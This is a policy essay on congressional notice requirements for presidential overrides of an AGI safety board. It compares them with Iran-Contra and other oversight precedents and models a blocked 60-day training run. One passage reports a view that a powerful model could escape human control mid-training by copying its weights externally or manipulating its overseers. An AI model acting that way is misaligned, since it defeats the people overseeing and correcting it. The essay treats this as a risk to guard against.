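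A president might also drop an override because he expects trouble. For that, he only has to believe that Congress would find out and that its reaction would hurt him.

### Recording the override

In 1982 the CIA armed Eden Pastora under a finding written for a different purpose, after John Poindexter decided that no new one was needed. The managers of an AGI project could similarly describe a blocked training run as part of one the board had already approved. They could also split the run into smaller ones. Hastings-Woodhouse would give her Board authority over training a large model at a new threshold of computing power, so a manager could keep each run just below the threshold, much as Oliver North tried to keep missile orders below $14 million. Developers can also make a model more capable without new training by letting it run for longer on a problem, as Barnett (2026) points out in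 *The Closing Window*.

An override should be easier to identify than a change in a covert operation, because it starts with a dated refusal from the board. But the board can refuse only if somebody asks it for approval. It would therefore be safer for the board to decide what falls within its authority than for the executive branch to decide.

Congress has done something like this for nuclear weapons plants. Under the U.S. Code's *Board recommendations* (2023), the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board itself determines whether a recommendation concerns an "imminent or severe threat" to public health and safety. If it does, the recommendation goes to the president as well as the energy secretary, and the president must decide whether to accept it. The secretary therefore can't keep the matter from the president by calling it routine. An AGI board would also need access to the project's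 computing records to find runs nobody had shown it.

### Accepting the duty

Reagan's lawyers read "timely" as permission to wait, and his NSC staff decided that the Boland amendment didn't cover them. The Bergdahl exchange of 2014 is a good test of whether clearer wording would prevent such readings, because the law on Guantánamo transfers set a fixed 30-day notice period and banned spending on transfers made without that notice.

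The Pentagon's lawyers still argued that a transfer was lawful once the defense secretary had made certain security determinations, even if Congress had not been notified. They read the spending ban as covering only unlawful transfers, so they concluded that it did not apply to this one. GAO, Congress's auditor, rejected this argument and found the spending illegal in *Department of Defense--Compliance with Statutory Notification Requirement* (2014). Its general counsel, Susan Poling, replied that the lawyers' reading would make the notice requirement meaningless.

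Poling was right, but she would not have had to argue the point if Congress had stated that a transfer without notice was unlawful. A law on overrides should state explicitly that an override order has no legal effect until Congress has received notice.

A president with willing lawyers may be able to get around any wording, but clear wording leaves them with worse arguments. In 1986 Charles Cooper could claim that the statute allowed the delay. In 2014 the Pentagon had to claim that breaking a mandatory rule had no consequences, or that the rule was unconstitutional, and the auditors rejected the first claim.

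A law can also fail because its definitions are too narrow. Patell and Guest discuss a 2014 bill on war powers that covered combat operations "involving members of the armed forces" and lasting more than a week. An attack with weapons designed by AI might involve no troops and end within a day. Similarly, a law that covered only overrides of a refusal to train a model would miss an order to connect an existing model to the internet.

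### Hearing in time

The January 1986 finding stayed secret for 290 days. Congress could still have stopped the arms sales partway through, since the missiles went in separate deliveries and those still in American warehouses endangered no one. Stopping an AI model late is much less useful.

According to Barnett, nobody knows how to prove that a developer has deleted a trained model. Training normally produces many copies on different chips, as well as versions saved during the process. The weights of the top open models (the numbers that make up the trained system) take up only about a terabyte. A model that needed 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can run on just a few.

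Barnett worries mainly about proving deletion to rival governments. Congress has an easier job, because it could order officials to lock the model away and could send inspectors to check. But the inspectors would depend heavily on the people who had overridden the board to tell them where the copies were.

Notice might come too late if the project gave it only before using a model, because training could itself be dangerous. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks a sufficiently powerful model could escape human control before training was complete, for example by copying its weights to outside computers or manipulating its overseers. She also mentions the possibility, speculative but not thoroughly refuted, that an AI could improve itself far beyond human ability within hours or minutes.

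Notice within 48 hours would be useless if the danger became irreversible before Congress received it. If the danger builds up over weeks, notice early in the run could still help. Barnett thinks nobody can identify the point of no return beforehand. He doesn't discuss notice laws, but if he is right, Congress can't set a sensible deadline by counting back from that point, which is a good reason to require notice before training starts.

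### Understanding the objection

Senator Rockefeller couldn't evaluate a surveillance program in 2003 without a technician or a lawyer, and an AI training run would be harder to judge. In Just Security, Deeks describes national security AI as a "double black box" because secrecy hides the government's decision from outsiders, and the officials making that decision often can't tell why the AI recommended what it did.

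Before training, nobody knows exactly what the model will be able to do. Experts would disagree about the danger, and not all of them would have studied it. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a survey of 111 AI experts, most of whom had never heard of basic concepts in the study of catastrophic risk. A president could easily find a respected scientist to say the board was wrong.

But members could judge an override without settling the technical argument, just as Nancy Pelosi could see what was wrong with secretly funding candidates in Iraq without technical advice. They would need to know that the body Congress created to judge such questions had refused permission, by what vote and for what reasons, and why the president disagreed.

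Notice can restrain an override only if the briefing makes the board's refusal prominent. Senators missed the harbor mining in 1984 because the CIA told them so little about it. The committees should get the board's reasons in the board's own words, along with whatever the White House wants to add.

### Being able to act

The best precedent is from 1983, when the Senate intelligence committee refused to fund the contras until Reagan signed a new finding. An AGI project would probably need far more money than the contras did, which should give Congress more leverage.

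The difficulty is timing. The senators could bargain because the program's money was about to run out, whereas a project might have money in hand for a training run that takes two months. After the mining scandal of April 1984, Congress took about six months to cut off military aid to the contras. Private income could weaken Congress further. If the government built AGI with companies that sold AI services, their revenue might free the project from the appropriations committees, as the profits from Iran partly freed North. (That is speculation, but the arrangement isn't far-fetched.)

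Members of Congress can affect an override without passing a law. They can threaten next year's budget, call the board to testify, or persuade the president in private. Their threats are credible only if enough members know about the override. Notice to the Gang of Eight would leave out most of the members who vote on the project's funding, so the full committees that fund and oversee the project should receive notice.

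### Punishing silence

The covert action law still sets no penalty for failing to notify Congress, and recent cases are no more encouraging than Iran-Contra. The Miami Herald noted that GAO's opinion on the Bergdahl exchange lacked the force of law. The Spokesman-Review's *GAO lawyer* reports that the White House declined to comment on the opinion, while a Pentagon spokesman insisted that the exchange was lawful and said the Justice Department agreed.

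The inspectors general dismissed in 2025 also won in court but did not get their jobs back. According to CBS News' *Judge won't reinstate 8 government watchdogs fired by Trump*, Judge Ana Reyes held that they had not shown irreparable harm. Bloomberg Law's *Inspectors General Fired by Trump Denied Order to Resume Work* (2025) quotes her as saying that being unable to do their jobs for 30 days was not irreparable harm.

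A judge might see an AGI override differently, though no court has considered the question. Thirty days would be half of a 60-day training run, and no court could order the engineers to undo the training afterwards. If a court agreed that the board's members had a right to sue, they might therefore have a stronger case for an emergency order than the inspectors general did.

Notice could also restrain a president through the threat of political punishment. Reagan's popularity suffered when the arms sales became public, but Patell and Guest give a reason to doubt that a president would fear this as much with AGI at stake. Writing about promises to foreign rivals, they argue that if powerful AI gave the United States an enormous advantage, the damage to its reputation from breaking such a promise could look trivial by comparison, and American voters might not mind.

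The same reasoning probably applies to breaking the duty to notify Congress. A president confident that the run would succeed could expect voters to forgive him for hiding it. If it went disastrously wrong, punishing him would not undo the damage. Congress would do better to aim penalties at officials and contractors, who have less to gain from the override and more to fear from a prosecutor. A pardon could still protect them from federal charges, however.

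### A blocked 60-day training run

Suppose an AGI project's board rejects a training run that would take 60 days. Five days later, on day 0, the president orders the engineers to go ahead anyway, and the data center is ready to start that afternoon. Congress's remaining options depend on the notice rule.

*"Timely" notice.* The president's lawyers advise him that telling Congress might alert China and that his report can wait until the danger has passed. If he waits as long as Reagan did, Congress will find out on day 290, 230 days after the run ends. Members could then hold hearings, demand an account of every copy and restrict money for later models, but they could no longer affect this one. By then, the project could have completed three more runs of the same length.

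AI would also have improved in the meantime. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. Compounded over 290 days, that is a factor of between about 2.4 and 26. By the time Congress heard, the project could reach the same level on the same chips in about 25 days on the slowest estimate, and in two or three days on the fastest.

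This arithmetic assumes a steady rate, and the range is so wide that neither end deserves much confidence. It also counts only gains in efficiency, not progress from buying more chips. But even at the slowest estimated rate, members would be debating a model the project could already have surpassed.

If notice is given within 48 hours, Congress learns of the override by day 2, with 58 days of training left. Members have time to question the board and press the president to reconsider. To stop the run by law, they would still need his signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers, and they would have less than a third of the time Congress needed for the contra ban. They could more realistically bargain over what happens after day 60, for example by seeking a promise not to use the model until the board has tested it.

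Congress could withhold money and computing power from the project until the committees have received the president's notice. By itself, this would gain Congress only two days over the 48-hour rule, because the president could send the notice in the morning and start training in the afternoon. To give members time to respond, Congress would have to add a waiting period.

There are precedents for a 15-day wait. GAO cites a 2009 law that barred the Department of Homeland Security from shifting more than $5 million between programs unless it told the appropriations committees 15 days ahead. The Secret Service spent $5.1 million before anyone told the committees, and GAO found that this too was illegal. In the example, a 15-day wait would move the start of training to day 15 and its end to day 75.

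Whether a notice rule restrains an override depends heavily on who controls the money or the chips. The Pentagon could ignore the Guantánamo rule because it held both the prisoners and the funds. Even so, the Miami Herald reports that it had never before released a detainee without the 30 days' notice. The condition had apparently worked until the president badly wanted an exception, and an AGI rule would have to work in that same situation.

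A stronger rule would require someone else to control the computing power. It could forbid a company that owned the data center to switch on the chips until the committees' clerks confirmed that the notice had arrived, which would give the company's managers their own legal reasons to wait. The president might try to compel them under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government require companies to accept defense contracts, though Hastings-Woodhouse notes that experts dispute how far its powers reach. The clerks would confirm only delivery, because a committee that could stop the run by refusing to sign for the notice would have a veto.

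Under a duty to report, the board sends its refusal and its reasons to the committees as soon as it votes, on day −5. Congress then learns of the refusal before the president decides whether to override it, and his cooperation isn't needed.

The nuclear board's emergency procedure is close to this. After the president receives an urgent recommendation from the board, the U.S. Code requires the board to send it promptly to six congressional committees and make it public. The president must then promptly tell the same committees what he decided and why. An exception for classified information limits only what the public sees.

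The procedure has flaws that an AGI law shouldn't copy. "Promptly" is no more precise than "timely". The board's ordinary procedure is also far too slow. The energy secretary gets 30 days to comment on a draft, 45 days to respond to the published version and, if he rejects it and the board insists, another 30 days to make a final decision. A 60-day training run would be over well before the 105 days he can take before explaining himself to Congress, and the board can give him extra time.

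| Rule | When Congress hears | Training still to come | What members could do | How a president might get around it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Timely" notice | Day 290, if he waits as long as Reagan did | None | Investigate, and restrict later models | Keep finding reasons to wait |
| Notice within 48 hours | Day 2 | 58 days | Question the board, and bargain over how the project uses the model | Miss the deadline |
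| Notice before money or chips are released, with a 15-day wait | Day 0 | All 60 days, starting on day 15 | Press him to reconsider before training starts | Take the money or chips anyway |
| The board reports its own refusal | Day −5 | All 60 days, starting on day 0 | Object before he decides | Dismiss the board, or don't consult it |

The last two rules would work best together. A waiting period alone leaves the president to describe the dispute, and he may describe it badly. With only the board's report, members would have the facts but just a few days to use them. Under any of the four rules, Congress would still have to pass a law to forbid the run.

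### Dismissing the board

A safety board can report that it was overridden only while it has members willing to do so. Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) reports a 6–3 ruling that June upholding Trump's dismissal of Rebecca Slaughter without cause from the Federal Trade Commission. The ruling overturned a 91-year-old precedent that had protected members of independent agencies from such dismissals. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* says the decision probably also ends that protection at other commission-style agencies that exercise executive power, for instance by issuing binding regulations.

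A board that could forbid a training run would very likely count as exercising executive power. A board that only advised and reported to Congress would have a better argument that it didn't, though the courts might disagree. If this reasoning is right, giving the board a veto would make its members easier to dismiss.

If the refusal reaches the committees on the day of the vote, the president gains little by dismissing the members the next morning. But he could replace them before they vote, leaving no refusal to report. Congress could require advance notice of any dismissal, as it did for inspectors general, but Trump dismissed inspectors general without giving that notice.

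### Where the comparison with Iran-Contra fails

A secret training run would be faster and harder to judge than the Iran-Contra operations, and it might also be less likely to be exposed. Foreigners whom the White House didn't control exposed both of those operations, and a training run inside the United States might not involve any such people.

AI could also reduce the number of people who know about an override. Barnett argues that rules aimed at human researchers will matter much less once AI systems can do the research. Whistleblower protections would presumably matter less too, since a project that needs fewer engineers has fewer who might object.

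For now, though, a frontier training run is much harder to hide inside the government than the Enterprise was. North needed a few trusted associates and some Swiss accounts. A run on tens of thousands of chips needs engineers, data center staff, contractors and a lot of electricity, and the computers keep logs. North and his secretary could not have shredded a contractor's records the way they shredded the paper in his office. Barnett warns that even tamper-proof logs would not prove that nobody had copied the weights, but Congress would mainly need the logs to show that the run had taken place, which is much easier.

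Having many witnesses does not guarantee that any of them will tell Congress. Scientists on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, objected in the Franck Report and the Szilard Petition to using them on Japan. They made their case inside the executive branch, and the government dropped the bombs anyway.

Hastings-Woodhouse wants a formal channel for dissent, modeled on one at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. There, a three-person panel reviews an employee's technical objection, and the employee can stay anonymous by having someone else present the case. But nobody has tested whether whistleblower law protects people who use such channels. Contractors are protected if they report a "substantial and specific danger", which is hard to prove when experts disagree about the risk. She mentions a proposal to protect anyone who reasonably believes that speaking up would make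 a catastrophe less likely. To support notice to Congress, the protection should explicitly cover anyone who tells the committees that the project has ignored a refusal.

A safety board with a duty to report its objections to Congress would be the biggest difference from 1986, when Shultz and Weinberger objected only within the executive branch. Because the board would report routinely, its members would not have to choose between loyalty to the president and going public.

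### The case against strict notice

The most serious worry about leaks is how rivals would respond. If China learned that the president had overruled his own safety experts to build a more powerful model, it might speed up its own project or try to sabotage the American one. It might even attack first, as Patell and Guest fear.

That is a good argument for protecting the notice and leaving out technical details that would help someone copy the model, but a weaker one for not sending a notice at all. Hundreds of people on the project might already know about the run, and a rival might detect it from satellite images or power use. And if Patell and Guest are right that congressional oversight could reassure rivals, keeping the run secret from Congress also harms security.

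Emergencies justify less delay in notifying Congress of a veto override than of a covert action. In William Colby's hypothetical, a cable gave the CIA three hours to seize an opportunity. A training run takes weeks, and holding a 60-day run for two days to tell Congress first would lengthen it by about 3 percent. A 15-day wait would lengthen it by 25 percent, which a president in a close race to build AGI could reasonably resent.

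An order to *use* an existing model could be much more urgent. If a foreign government were attacking the electricity grid and the project had a model that could stop the attack, the president shouldn't have to notify a committee before using it. Congress could require notice beforehand for training and within 48 hours for emergency use. Neither rule should delay a decision to stop a run or shut down a model.

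The constitutional objection is the hardest to answer, because presidents of both parties have made it. When President Obama signed the 30-day Guantánamo rule in 2013, he wrote that it would violate the separation of powers "in certain circumstances". The Pentagon later claimed, according to GAO, that giving notice would have interfered with the president's duty to protect Americans abroad and members of the armed forces. It added that Congress couldn't use its spending power to impose a rule it had no power to impose directly. GAO declined to decide the question but said that a law Congress has passed and a president has signed deserves a "heavy presumption" that it is constitutional.

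A president would have a weaker claim to withhold notice of an ordinary override than in Iran-Contra. No hostages would be in danger, no negotiations would be under way, and the training run would take place in the United States with money from Congress. His lawyers would argue that AGI is a military program and that he is commander in chief, an argument that would be more persuasive in wartime. No court has ruled on such an argument about AI.

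The *Slaughter* decision could also affect the veto. The justices ruled on whether a president can dismiss an official, not on whether he can reverse a decision that a statute assigns to a board. But a president's lawyers would probably argue that if he can dismiss the members for refusing, he can overrule the refusal directly. If the courts agreed, Congress could not make a safety veto binding on the president, and a duty to tell Congress about overrides might be the strongest rule it could enact.
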